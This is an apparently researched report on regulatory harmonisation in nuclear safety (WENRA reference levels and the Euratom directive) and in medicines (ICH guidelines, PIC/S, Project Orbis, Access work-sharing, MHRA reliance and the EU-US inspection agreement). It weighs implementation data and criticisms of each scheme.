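The target for implementing the 2014 levels was 2017. WENRA stated in 2018 that most member countries had finished the work or were close to finishing, but the country figures in its *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) are more mixed. On 1 January 2018, three of the 17 countries had no levels missing, and eight lacked more than a tenth of the list. One of those eight was Lithuania, which had already closed its only plant and no longer needed many of its missing levels.

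WENRA revised the list again in 2020, bringing it to 362 levels. The revision added material on leadership and obsolete equipment, and widened the sections on fire and natural hazards to cover all internal and external hazards. The latest figures are in WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026).

| Date | Levels compared | Who checked the scores | Result for national rules |
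|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 study | The original list | Other members | 55% A, 4% B, 41% C |
| October 2015 | The 101 new or changed levels | Other members | Between 13% and 87% of countries met each level |
| January 2018 | All 342 | No one outside the country | Three of 17 countries had no gaps; the largest number of gaps was 123 |
| January 2026 | All 362 | No one outside the country so far | At least five countries had no gaps; no more than one had over 25 |

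Across all the countries, about 11% of the levels were missing in January 2018 and less than 3% in January 2026. The text of national rules has therefore largely converged, but this took about two decades, and each revision of the levels reopened gaps in countries that had closed them. The regulators have decided to pause revisions. France's regulator, ASN, reported that WENRA expects the reactor levels to remain valid for ten years unless something urgent arises. WENRA (2025) planned to remove overlaps between its lists and freeze them in early 2026 to give national legal systems a stable text to work with.

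The pledge has also softened. In 2005 the regulators committed to a date, but in the terms of reference they adopted in November 2023 (reprinted in WENRA's *Waste and Spent Fuel Storage Safety Reference Levels*, 2024), they committed to "strive for" implementation and to benchmark it.

### What counts as harmonised

The annual figures are each country's own assessment, and WENRA had not finished its peer review of the 2020 list when it published the January 2026 numbers. Countries cannot count a draft rule, even one that is only waiting for a minister's signature, but they can count a published rule that has not yet come into force. A level can therefore appear as harmonised before operators have to comply with it.

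In the chart, a level also counts as harmonised if a country puts it only in non-binding guidance. After the 2014 revision, Belgium planned to put its missing levels into a royal decree, while France planned to put its missing levels on natural hazards into guides. WENRA treats the two alike because regulators use guidance when they grant licences and supervise operators. This is a fair argument in nuclear regulation, but it would be much weaker in a field where companies need no licence.

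A larger difficulty is that the plants were ahead of the rules from the start. If 88% of the answers about plants were already A in 2006, the list cannot have caused most of that compliance. A representative of the European operators' group ENISS said the figure showed that licence holders had always acted on their own initiative, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Safety at nuclear plants*. WENRA also mentioned the operators' initiative, but added that operators may have been responding to regulators' decisions and informal agreements that did not meet its definition of a rule. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

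The project did lead to some changes in plants. Besides Belgium's 35 gaps and Germany's 28, Hungarian plants had to close 37 and had dealt with 13 by the time of the 2011 report. The new rules also made it harder for operators to stop the safety practices they already followed. WENRA refused to count voluntary agreements for this reason, and the same reason would apply to any industry whose safety practices depend on the goodwill of companies under commercial pressure.

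Greenpeace (2021) made the opposite complaint, that gaps in the rules leave plants unimproved. It argued that if a country has not adopted a level, the operator has no duty to upgrade the plant, and the authorities can keep calling the plant safe because it meets outdated requirements. In Spain, one of its examples, the regulator had told the peer reviewers that it already applied the level on extreme natural events in practice and only had to write the two numbers into its rules, which it planned to do by December 2017. A national update that month still listed the work as unfinished. Greenpeace also found that the regulator had waited until May 2015 to order a new assessment of earthquake risk, which the operators were not due to finish until 2021.

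The Spanish delays weaken the defence that "we already do this in practice". But Greenpeace recorded weaknesses at 11 plants and deliberately left out good practice, so its study cannot show how common such delays are. It also does not show that a formal rule would have made the Spanish assessment faster.

### The 2023 check on actual plants

WENRA had checked countries' written rules more rigorously than what operators had built. In 2018 its working group began examining plants more closely, and it published the results in November 2023. The group chose ten of the 342 levels, all about managing accidents beyond the plant's original design. For each level it listed the possible technical solutions, and each country reported which ones its plants had installed and when. Other countries then asked questions until they found the answers convincing.

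The group judged that most countries had fully put the ten levels into practice. Five countries had partial results on at least one level:

- Bulgaria and Czechia were still building systems for cooling molten fuel at some reactors, and Czechia was also working on controlling pressure in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.
- Hungary had not finished an independent water supply for long-term cooling or its additional diesel generators.
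- The Netherlands was reconsidering whether staff could keep working in a control room during a severe accident.
- Ukraine was still discussing whether certain equipment could withstand superheated steam.

A full score did not always mean that the work was finished. The group recorded the level on protecting the containment from excess pressure as met everywhere, although Ukraine had not been able to complete the filtered vents on some units at Zaporizhzhia because of the Russian occupation.

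WENRA's reference level on combustible gases sets a goal without prescribing a method. Hydrogen can explode inside a reactor building during a severe accident, as it did at Fukushima. Pressurised water reactors in the WENRA countries use devices that convert hydrogen to water without electricity. Boiling water reactors in Finland and Sweden fill the containment with nitrogen, so that hydrogen has too little oxygen to burn. Both approaches meet the reference level, and requiring one of them would have forced some countries to redesign plants for no clear benefit.

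WENRA states that nobody verified the situation in the plants, so the results rest on documents and questioning. The group also did not check whether the equipment was powerful enough or adequately qualified for every accident scenario, which is the job of national regulators. Covering ten levels took almost six years. At that pace, checking all 342 levels in the same depth would take about two centuries. WENRA concluded that it should streamline any similar exercise.

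### A voluntary text before a binding directive

WENRA wrote a separate set of safety objectives for new reactors. It published a study in December 2009 and a formal statement in November 2010, according to WENRA's *Publications*, and a more detailed report in 2013. According to WENRA's *Reactor Harmonisation Working Group (RHWG)*, several countries expected to license new reactors, and the regulators wanted to press for the same improvements so that designers would face similar expectations everywhere. They wrote the objectives in general terms, as improvements over existing plants, partly to make them easier for the public to understand.

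A central idea in this work is to avoid early or large releases of radioactivity. An early release happens before the authorities have time to protect people nearby, and a large one requires protective measures that they cannot limit in area or time. Designers are expected to show that accidents causing such releases are physically impossible or extremely unlikely.

In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive and required member states to write the changes into national law by August 2017. Article 8a of the amended text, Directive 2014/87/Euratom, makes preventing early and large releases a legal objective for new plants. For existing plants, the same objective is the reference for reasonably practicable improvements.

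The regulators agreed on their voluntary objectives about four years before the law, when governments did not yet need such a goal. Because the objectives came first and dealt with the same problem, they probably influenced the law. But WENRA had based them on the IAEA's fundamental safety principles, which were also available to the directive's drafters, and the Fukushima accident had created political pressure for new law.

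The directive then helped regulators turn the voluntary levels into national rules. Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain linked their updates for the 2014 levels to transposing the directive. Spain, for example, planned to put one of its six missing levels into the royal decree it had to write anyway. The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to transpose a directive, but not for failing to adopt a reference level. Attaching the levels to compulsory work therefore gave regulators a legal deadline and the attention of ministries. However, the directive does not bind Switzerland or Ukraine, and no longer binds the UK, so the voluntary list still covers more countries than the law does.

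The directive also left regulators to work out what "timely" and "reasonably practicable" improvements mean for a 40-year-old reactor, and in 2017 WENRA published guidance on applying Article 8a. WENRA later chose the ten levels for its check on plants partly because they were connected to that article. Many of the improvements the check found predated the directive, which in those cases confirmed work that regulators and operators had already begun, as the national rules had done with the first list.

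The directive has also given WENRA a lasting role. It requires member states to review each other's work on a chosen safety topic every six years. The first review, in 2017, dealt with ageing plants, and WENRA's working group wrote its technical specification. WENRA then used the findings to revise the ageing section of its 2020 list. European regulators have asked it to prepare the third review, and WENRA (2026) is considering three topics: operating experience, climate change and natural hazards, and electricity grid instability.

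## How shared drug guidelines became national requirements

Regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the US began writing shared guidelines in 1990 through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whereas nuclear regulators wrote the WENRA reference levels themselves. ICH aims to reduce animal testing and spare companies from repeating clinical trials for each market, according to FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024). It has issued about 70 guidelines, on subjects such as shelf life and how to run a trial. By November 2024 it had 23 members and 38 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

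### From a proposal to an agreed text

Members propose topics, and the Assembly, in which all members sit, chooses among them. An informal group writes a concept paper that sets out the objectives. An expert working group then takes the topic through a fixed procedure, most of which RAPS describes in a textbook chapter:

1. The experts write a draft that they all accept.
2. The Assembly confirms that the draft has enough scientific support. The regulators then turn it into a draft guideline and endorse it.
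3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments for the working group.
4. The Assembly adopts the final guideline.
5. Each regulator brings the guideline into its own system.

An official from one of the regulators works with the group's scientific leader and takes any dispute they cannot settle to ICH's Management Committee. If the Assembly cannot reach consensus, it holds a vote in which only regulators take part, according to the Pan American Health Organization.

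For ICH's first 25 years, regulators decided on the guidelines jointly with trade associations, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, and the drug manufacturers' international federation initially housed and funded the secretariat. Critics objected that industry representatives were chairing committees that set regulatory standards. ICH reserved the chair for regulators in 2012, and in 2015 it clarified that regulators lead and opened its membership to more countries.

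Members also give up most of their freedom to edit the result. FDA offices reviewing one of the agency's own draft guidances can ask for significant changes, but they can make only minor editorial changes to an ICH text, because anything larger needs fresh approval from every ICH party. The FDA therefore settles internal objections earlier. Before the expert group starts work, the agency's representatives list the offices they will consult and the people who must approve the text, and they collect those approvals before the group signs off. The FDA also warns its staff that a long delay in one country holds up everyone else and can damage trust.

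### What members must adopt, and with what force

ICH's regulatory members adopt the guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. ICH can't fine members that don't implement them, but it can limit those members' influence. It sorts the guidelines into three tiers by importance (Eglovitch, 2024, *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*). Tier 1 includes the guidelines on stability testing, the conduct of clinical trials and the manufacture of active ingredients. Tier 2 has five guidelines, four on safety reporting and medical terminology and one on the format of applications. ICH surveys its newer members partly to find out which of them qualify to stand for election to the Management Committee.

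Regulators usually adopt an ICH text as official guidance. The FDA issues it as FDA guidance, and in the EU, EMA's committee for human medicines implements it as a European guideline. In Japan, the health ministry issues it as a notification, an administrative notice rather than a statute. Some later members go further. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2026), for example, adopted ICH's quality guidelines as binding references in March 2026. Even where the guidance is not binding, companies rarely ignore it, because they need each regulator's approval and would have to defend any other method to each one separately.

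### The common technical document

The common technical document, ICH guideline M4, sets a shared format for applications to sell a drug. Before it existed, a company applying in Japan prepared a summary called the GAIYO. Europe required expert reports and tables, and the FDA had its own guidance on format, according to the guideline text published by PMDA, the Japanese regulator. A company applying in all three places had to assemble three dossiers from the same studies.

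The shared format has five modules. Module 1 holds each region's own forms and is technically not part of the common document, as DIA Global Forum's *How Did We Get Here?* points out. Module 2 contains summaries, Module 3 the evidence on quality and manufacturing, Module 4 the laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 the clinical trials.

ICH's steering committee released the draft guideline on the common technical document (CTD) for comment on 20 July 2000, and the final text came out that November, according to EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)*. Regulators gave companies until July 2003 to prepare. That month, the CTD format became legally mandatory for new medicines in the EU and Japan, but only "strongly recommended" in the US, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*.

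The EU made the format binding through *Commission Directive 2003/63/EC* (2003), which cites the ICH consensus in its preamble. The directive replaced the annex to the EU's medicines code that lists what an application must contain. It required applicants to present their material in the five modules and follow the European Commission's guidance on the format. The Commission adopted the directive on 25 June 2003 and applied it from 1 July, although member states had until 31 October to adjust their national laws. The Commission could act this quickly because the code already allowed it to update the technical annex after consulting a committee of member states.

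The FDA had no comparable shortcut. PharmaVoice (2001) reported that Congress would have to change the law to make the format mandatory. Coghill, in the trade publication BioWorld, blamed the agency's slow rule-making and quoted an industry official who expected a mandate by 2005, but the mandate did not come until 2017.

In July 2012, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit applications in whatever electronic format the FDA specified in guidance, starting at least 24 months after the agency published the final version. FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014) omits the usual statement that guidance is only a recommendation, because it "contains only binding provisions". The FDA does not accept an application in the wrong format unless it has granted an exemption or waiver. The electronic version of the common technical document became compulsory for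 marketing applications on 5 May 2017, and for commercial applications to test drugs in people a year later. The FDA can require updated versions at shorter notice without another vote in Congress.

By the end of 2014, companies were using the electronic format for 87% of submissions related to new drug applications, according to the consultancy ProPharma Group's *FDA Sets A Deadline For Electronic Submission Of Drug Applications*. Even without a legal duty, companies had good reason to use the format because they also needed it for Europe and Japan. But the figure overstates purely voluntary use, because companies had known since 2012 that a mandate was coming.

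In the month the format became mandatory, ICH (2003) reported that putting it into practice was still "a major focus of discussions". Its experts were writing answers to questions about how finely to subdivide documents, and the group in charge of the electronic version had many change requests. All this work concerned the order of documents, on which regulators had little reason to disagree.

The format specifies where a study goes in the dossier, but not which studies a company must do or how a regulator should judge them. If a company finds liver damage in rats at high doses, reviewers in Tokyo and Amsterdam will find the report in the same numbered part of Module 4, but one may consider the damage a serious warning and the other irrelevant to patients. Still, having the same pages in the same order lets reviewers divide the reading between them, which later made joint reviews practical.

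### How fully members implement the guidelines

ICH commissioned surveys in 2019, 2021 and 2024 to check whether its members had implemented its guidelines. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British subsidiary of the data company Clarivate, ran the two most recent. The 2024 survey covered 64 guidelines, 19 authorities and 26 international companies, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. Every authority answered, as did 70% of the companies. The authorities reported which guidelines they had implemented, the companies reported which ones they believed each authority had implemented, and the two sets of answers largely agreed.

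The survey distinguishes implementation, meaning that an authority has adopted a guideline, from adherence, meaning roughly that it follows the guideline in practice. GMP Publishing reports the main results:

| Members | Guidelines | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five founding and standing members, including the EU, Japan and the US | Selected Tier 3 guidelines | Implemented 86–100%; adhered to 28–86% |
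| Ten later members, including Brazil, China and the UK | Tier 2 guidelines | Implemented and adhered to 40–100%; nine of the ten reached at least 80% |
| The same ten later members | Tier 3 guidelines | Implemented and adhered to 5–95%; seven of the ten reached at least 50% |

The later members are catching up. Their average for Tier 2 rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. The 2024 average must have a different basis from the range in the table, since nine authorities at 80% or more and one at 40% would average at least 76%. The common technical document was one of the guidelines that still caused difficulty more than 20 years after it became mandatory in the EU and Japan.

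Founding members adopt almost all ICH guidelines but have been slower to follow some of them. They scored lowest on four guidelines that ICH finished in 2022, on subjects such as continuous manufacturing and animal cancer tests, so part of the gap is probably due to how recent those guidelines were. The survey covered a selection of Tier 3 guidelines for these members, so their scores can't be reliably compared directly with those of later members.

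In the 2019 survey, observers were the most likely to modify a guideline when adopting it, and founding and standing members were the least likely, according to RAPS. The authorities all considered their changes justified and insisted that the changes added no requirements. In the 2021 survey, RAPS reported, the explanations for slow uptake included a lack of staff or other capacity, conflicts with local requirements, and a poor understanding of the guideline.

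These surveys are less rigorous than WENRA's peer reviews, in which regulators had to show each other the text of their rules. Their one advantage is that companies file applications in many countries and are likely to notice when an authority asks for something extra. Neither method shows whether two regulators applying the same guideline reach the same decision.

### How a binding inspection treaty became a voluntary scheme

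Regulators also inspect the factories that make medicines. In October 1970 the ten countries of the European Free Trade Association signed a convention to recognize each other's inspections. It was the first agreement of its kind for medicines factories, according to *Inside PIC/S* (Graberg, 2011). Eight more countries joined later, including Germany, France and Australia.

The convention stopped growing because of a conflict with European law. Pharmexcil, India's pharmaceutical export council, explains that only the European Commission could sign such agreements with countries outside Europe, and the Commission was not a party to the convention. The EU countries in the convention therefore could not accept new members from outside Europe. Australia was the last country to join, in January 1993.

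On 2 November 1995 the inspectorates created the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme alongside the convention, and the two together are called PIC/S. The scheme is an informal arrangement between regulatory authorities, so no government has to sign a treaty. It kept the convention's aims, including mutual recognition of inspections. But according to Healthcare Packaging, the scheme's chair told a conference that members don't have to accept one another's inspection reports or even exchange information.

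The scheme has since grown to 57 authorities on several continents, according to PIC/S. Because the binding arrangement was closed to these countries, this growth does not prove that countries prefer voluntary ones. Regulators also later negotiated binding recognition separately, as the EU and the US did for inspections.

PIC/S members use a common guide to good manufacturing practice, which largely follows the EU's guidelines. For example, PIC/S adapted the EU's requirements for medicines used in trials and for the "qualified person" who certifies each batch, according to Citeline's *PIC/S Adapts EU IMP & QP Requirements In Updated GMP Guide*. National authorities adopt the guide in different ways. Australia gives it legal force by issuing a determination, under its medicines law, that names the edition manufacturers must follow. When PIC/S revises the guide, Australia has to amend the determination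 before the new edition becomes binding there.

Authorities that want to join the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) have a reason to adopt its guide to good manufacturing practice, because the scheme assesses applicants and admits only those with a comparable inspection system. The EU's draft annex on AI in medicines manufacturing, which European inspectors wrote with PIC/S, could come to apply to factories outside Europe in the same way.

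### The dispute over cancer tests in animals

John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and Tim Reed argued in the early 2000s that ICH had lowered some safety standards in the name of harmonising them. Their main example was testing drugs on animals for cancer risk. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, extended the argument using 53 interviews, mainly with regulators, company scientists and other researchers in Europe and the US.

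By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, western Europe and Japan already required companies to run long-term cancer studies, usually lasting 18 to 24 months, in both rats and mice. Abraham and Ballinger conclude that ICH had nothing to harmonise here and was aiming to reduce testing. The long studies matter because quick laboratory tests detect drugs that damage DNA but miss drugs that cause cancer in other ways.

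Industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study, arguing that mouse tumours were irrelevant to people. The FDA refused, because the drugs most dangerous to people tend to cause cancer in more than one species. In 1997 the parties compromised by letting companies replace the long mouse study with a six-month study in mice genetically altered to develop tumours sooner. Nobody had yet validated these short tests for screening drugs.

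An industry-funded institute then organised the $35 million validation. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tested 21 compounds, six that cause cancer in people and 15 that do not. Abraham and Ballinger see this mix as evidence of bias, because companies worry most about false alarms, while public health depends on catching carcinogens. The six carcinogens were tested in the altered mice 32 times. The results were correct in 17 tests (53%), wrong in nine and unclear in six.

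Regulators and industry instead describe the episode as joint learning about a new science. The short test was meant to accompany a long rat study. A US government institute found that the short tests detected more carcinogens when combined with a rat study than on their own. The new approach also uses fewer animals. Over two decades it became the most common way to meet the FDA's requirement, according to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*.

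The critics are right that ICH reduced what companies had to do, but their evidence that this endangered patients is weaker. Six carcinogens is a small sample, and Abraham and Ballinger do not identify a drug that caused cancer in patients because a company had skipped the long mouse study. They do report worrying signs. By the mid-2000s, the most widely used short test had been negative for 16 of the 17 drugs submitted to the FDA with it, most of which had tested positive in long rat studies. Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity had concluded that none of the short tests could replace the long mouse study.

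Abraham and Ballinger's case about industry's influence is strong for the validation programme, which companies paid for and ran. It is weaker for ICH as a whole, because the FDA blocked the proposal that industry and European regulators wanted. Regulators also later recommended that short studies use 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. Abraham and Ballinger interpret this as regulators rescuing their reputations after being too close to industry. Regulators who were simply learning might have done the same, though probably sooner, since the weak results were available from the start.

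ICH took more care when it considered dropping the long rat study for some drugs. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial run in which companies had to predict the outcome of a rat study, and say whether it was worth doing, before they saw any results. Up to five regulators judged each prediction independently, without knowing which company had made it. Industry members took no part in the regulators' discussions of individual cases. These steps answer some of the criticism of the earlier validation, although the regulators wrote the report on the study themselves.

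In 31 of the study's 45 complete cases, companies claimed that the rat study would add nothing, and at least one regulator agreed in 24. All the participating regulators agreed in only 12, so companies could have skipped 27% of the rat studies. In one of these 12 cases, the company and the regulators had all expected a heart drug to cause no tumours in rats, but the rats developed cancer of the uterus at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The regulators concluded that a heavier uterus in a shorter study can be a warning of hormonal effects and needs further investigation.

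ICH published the new approach in August 2022 as an addition to its guideline. Companies must still convince each regulator that a particular drug qualifies. The regulators were unanimous in only 28 of the 45 cases, even though they had the same documents and written criteria. Industry representatives have advised companies to request the exemption only when highly confident, because weak requests would add to the regulators' workload, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*.

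### What carried the texts into practice

The 14 years between the European and American mandates for the same format show how much existing legal powers affect how quickly a shared format becomes mandatory. The lack of a mandate affected companies' behavior less, because most used the format before they had to.

Access to markets explains much of this. Companies already needed approval in all three regions, so a shared guideline saved them work and gave industry a reason to supply experts and press regulators to adopt the results. However, an industry official told Coghill that many biotechnology companies might see the new format as a significant up-front investment.

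Industry demand also influenced which changes ICH took up. The short mouse test saved an estimated $750,000 per drug. Abraham and Ballinger's interviewees considered the time saved far more valuable, because a successful drug could spend longer on the market under patent. Companies have less reason to press for guidelines that add tests, so regulators have to push for such guidelines themselves.

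Regulators also need enough staff to help draft the guidelines. ICH usually has about 30 active working groups, and more than 700 experts contribute to them. The FDA appoints two senior experts to every group, or about 60 places, in addition to the colleagues who review drafts at home. Few regulators that joined later can match that, and some have struggled even to implement the finished guidelines.

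## When medicines regulators accept each other's reviews and inspections

Once companies filed much the same dossier in every large market, regulators could begin to use each other's work on it. Besides reliance and mutual recognition, they use work-sharing, in which several regulators examine one application at the same time. They either compare notes or divide the dossier between them. The EU and the US have a mutual recognition agreement for factory inspections, but each still decides for itself which drugs to approve.

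### Reviewing cancer drugs side by side

The FDA's cancer centre launched Project Orbis in May 2019 so that regulators in several countries could review the same cancer drug at the same time. Australia and Canada took part from the start, and Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK joined later. The programme accepts only drugs that meet the FDA's criteria for priority review. The regulators sign confidentiality agreements and share their assessments through an FDA template, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. The FDA can coordinate the questions to the company, but each partner may send its own. Each partner also reviews the drug and decides independently.

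On 17 September 2019 the three founding regulators of Orbis simultaneously approved a combination of two drugs for advanced endometrial cancer. In the first year companies submitted 60 applications, which led to 38 approvals, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis, and 88 of them had also been approved in at least one other country, according to Skerritt, Mayer and Francer's *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (2025). Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. Only a third of Orbis approvals were for new drugs, and most of the others extended the use of drugs already on the market.

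How closely the regulators work together depends on when the company files. In a Type A application, it files with the partner regulator at about the same time as with the FDA. In Type B, it files more than 30 days later, but the partner still attends the FDA's review meetings. In Type C, it usually files after the FDA has approved the drug, and the partner receives information without joining the meetings. Because Type C is the most common, much of Orbis is closer to reliance on the FDA's review than to joint review.

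*Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) compared 31 Orbis applications in Switzerland with 41 other cancer applications from the same two years. Companies filed the Orbis applications a median of 33 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 168 days for the others. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, took a median of 235.5 days to review the Orbis applications and 314 days for the others.

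Swissmedic reached the same decision as the FDA in 21 of 26 Orbis cases (81%) and in 31 of 41 others (76%). The difference amounts to roughly one decision, since about 20 of the 26 Orbis cases would have matched at the lower rate, though Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024) presents it as an increase in consistency. Of the 15 disagreements across both groups, 11 concerned new uses for existing drugs.

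### Dividing one dossier between regulators

Regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed the Access Consortium in 2007, and the UK joined after Brexit, according to International Pharma's *CPHI Milan newsletter*. A company that wants a shared review gives three to six months' notice and files dossiers that are identical except for the country-specific parts, according to MHRA's *Access New Active Substance (NAS) Work Sharing Initiative*. Each regulator reads the administrative forms and summaries for itself. For the modules on manufacturing, laboratory studies and clinical trials, one regulator usually does the full review. The others check its report, and the group sends the company a single list of questions. Each regulator then makes its own decision. By the end of 2023 the members had approved 60 new active substances this way.

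Patients outside the US often wait for a drug mainly because the company files there later. In 2022, six major regulators took between 322 and 430 days to approve a typical new drug, which is not a very wide range. But companies typically filed with EMA 66 days after their first submission anywhere, with Health Canada after 205 days, and with Swissmedic after 270. Both Access and Orbis shortened this delay, as the median differences collected by Skerritt and colleagues show:

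| Regulator | Access: filing | Access: review | Orbis: filing | Orbis: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days earlier | 27 days shorter | 395 days earlier | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 days earlier | 5 days shorter | 165 days earlier | 77 days shorter |
| Singapore | 347 days earlier | 86 days shorter | 39 days earlier | 94 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 257 days earlier | 102 days shorter | 233 days earlier | 120 days shorter |
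| Brazil | Not a member | Not a member | 90 days earlier | 50 days longer |
| Israel | Not a member | Not a member | 75 days earlier | 2 days longer |

The comparison group is drugs outside each programme, or other cancer drugs in the case of Orbis. These figures probably overstate the programmes' effect. A shared review works only if the company files in several countries at about the same time, so drugs that a company had planned to file late rarely enter one. Orbis also selects drugs that the FDA already considers urgent.

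Some companies avoid Access because certain members ask for much more manufacturing data than others. These differences persist even though ICH's guidelines also cover manufacturing.

Work-sharing could also erode local expertise. If one agency reviews all the animal studies for the group, toxicologists elsewhere see less raw evidence, and their agencies may lose the ability to judge it over time. The members' checks on each other's reports reduce this risk. Skerritt and colleagues, who work at the University of Melbourne and the drug company Eli Lilly, argue that medium-sized agencies gain confidence in Orbis by drawing on the FDA's large staff of cancer specialists. That is plausible, but the programmes' published results cover speed and decisions, and do not show whether reviewers' skills have grown or shrunk.

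Orbis also depends heavily on the FDA, which runs it and sets the criteria for which drugs can enter. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) mentions staff reductions at the FDA, and Pharma Manufacturing (2025) reported warnings that disruption to the agency's workforce could undermine inspections and reviews. Partners have each kept their own procedure and can still review a drug without the FDA, but they would lose much of the benefit of early filing if companies could no longer file for a joint review.

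### Using a review that another regulator has finished

The UK's medicines regulator, MHRA, opened its International Recognition Procedure on 1 January 2024, according to Wang, Zhang and Uddin in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*. A company can use it if a foreign regulator on MHRA's list has already approved the drug. The company must supply that regulator's complete assessment in English, with only personal information redacted, according to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025). Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance rather than recognition, because MHRA can object to the foreign assessment and makes the decision itself.

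Route A takes 60 days, and MHRA does not pause this period while it waits for answers. If MHRA finds major objections that the company cannot resolve in that time, it may move the application to Route B, which takes 110 days. MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* assigns some drugs to Route B from the start, for example when the foreign regulator gave only a conditional approval.

In September 2026, applications took a median of 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B, according to MHRA (2026). MHRA met its deadlines for all applications that month and for 96% since April. On the ordinary national route, where MHRA reviews a medicine from scratch, established medicines took a median of 200 days, but new active substances took 86, which was faster than Route B. These comparisons are limited because the routes handle different kinds of drugs and one month's figures may rest on few applications.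 MHRA's monthly figures do not include the number of applications, so they also don't show how much companies use the procedure.

Makers of generic drugs are satisfied with Britain's reliance on foreign reviews. Their trade body, Medicines UK, says that 85% of applications based on an EU approval finish in under three months, according to Pharmacy Business. That time starts when the company files in Britain. Reliance doesn't shorten the time British patients wait before then for the foreign regulator to finish and for the company to file again.

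A regulator that relies on another may repeat its mistakes. The risk is greatest when the original approval rested on limited evidence, as fast approvals of cancer drugs often do. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 cancer drugs that the FDA gave expedited approval between 2019 and 2023, before any other regulator did. Of the 39 main trials behind these approvals, 34 had no comparison group, and 38 based their main analysis on fewer than 200 patients.

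MHRA's exclusions keep many such drugs out of Route A. Besides drugs with conditional approvals, the agency excludes first-in-class substances and drugs that rely on trials without a comparison group. Skerritt and colleagues want MHRA to narrow these exclusions so more drugs can use the fast route. But the exclusions cover the cases in which a second review is most likely to catch an error.

New Zealand's planned route offers another protection by requiring prior approval from two major regulators. Skerritt and colleagues object that this will reduce the time saved. It will also add little safety if the second regulator relied on the first, because the two approvals would then rest largely on one review.

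In practice, regulators that rely on others depend mostly on EMA, whose reviews are often the easiest to use because unredacted FDA reports and translated Japanese reports are hard to get.

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a collaborative procedure for countries with small agencies. WHO first assesses a product through its prequalification programme, which guides purchases by UN agencies. If the manufacturer agrees, WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports in confidence with participating national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days and can still refuse the product. The objection about losing expertise is weaker for a regulator with only a handful of reviewers, because its alternative to relying on WHO may be a superficial review or a wait of several years.

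### The EU and US agreement on factory inspections

A factory that sells medicines in both the EU and the US must satisfy inspectors from both. Abram and Abdoo, two FDA officials, explained in *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership* that before the agreement took effect, the two sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. The FDA then had more than 4,600 establishments to inspect routinely, three-fifths of them abroad.

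In 1998 the two sides signed a broad mutual recognition agreement with an annex on medicines factories, but they never fully implemented the annex. In July 2012 the US Congress gave the FDA authority to recognise a foreign regulator's drug inspections if the FDA determined that the regulator could carry out inspections that met US requirements. The two sides then negotiated a new annex, which they completed in 2017.

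The EU and the FDA each had to confirm that the other had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect factories to an equivalent level. The EU had only the FDA to assess and accepted it in June 2017, while the FDA had to assess 28 national inspectorates, each with its own organisation and governance.

EU countries already audited each other's inspectorates against 78 indicators from PIC/S, a voluntary inspection scheme to which the FDA also belonged. FDA staff observed the audits, then watched inspectors from each country examine a drug factory. The FDA could therefore use the shared indicators and spend its time checking whether each country met them.

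The agreement took effect on 1 November 2017, when the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of a first group of countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA accepted Ireland's in June 2018, Poland's in February 2019, Germany's in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, on 11 July 2019. RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* reports that if any country had still been waiting four days later, the two sides would have gained the right to end the agreement, although they could have extended the deadline. According to Abram and Abdoo, the whole effort took five years.

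Industry had a reason to want the FDA to recognise every EU inspectorate. Until the FDA did, importers into the EU had to keep testing each batch of American medicines, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Hands Across the Sea for EU-US GMP*. From 11 July 2019 they could skip these tests if the manufacturer had made and tested the batch in the US and supplied a certificate.

The agreement covers most marketed medicines for people, including biological drugs, and their active ingredients. It permanently excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary immunological products. For now, it also excludes vaccines for people, medicines made from plasma, experimental medicines and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. The two sides were supposed to decide whether to include human vaccines by July 2022, but in June 2026 EMA still listed this as a decision for later. Both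 sides keep the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory.

Veterinary medicines needed a separate round of assessments. In May 2023, the EU accepted the FDA's inspections of factories that make these medicines, and the FDA accepted inspections by 16 EU countries. The FDA finished assessing the other EU countries in May 2026.

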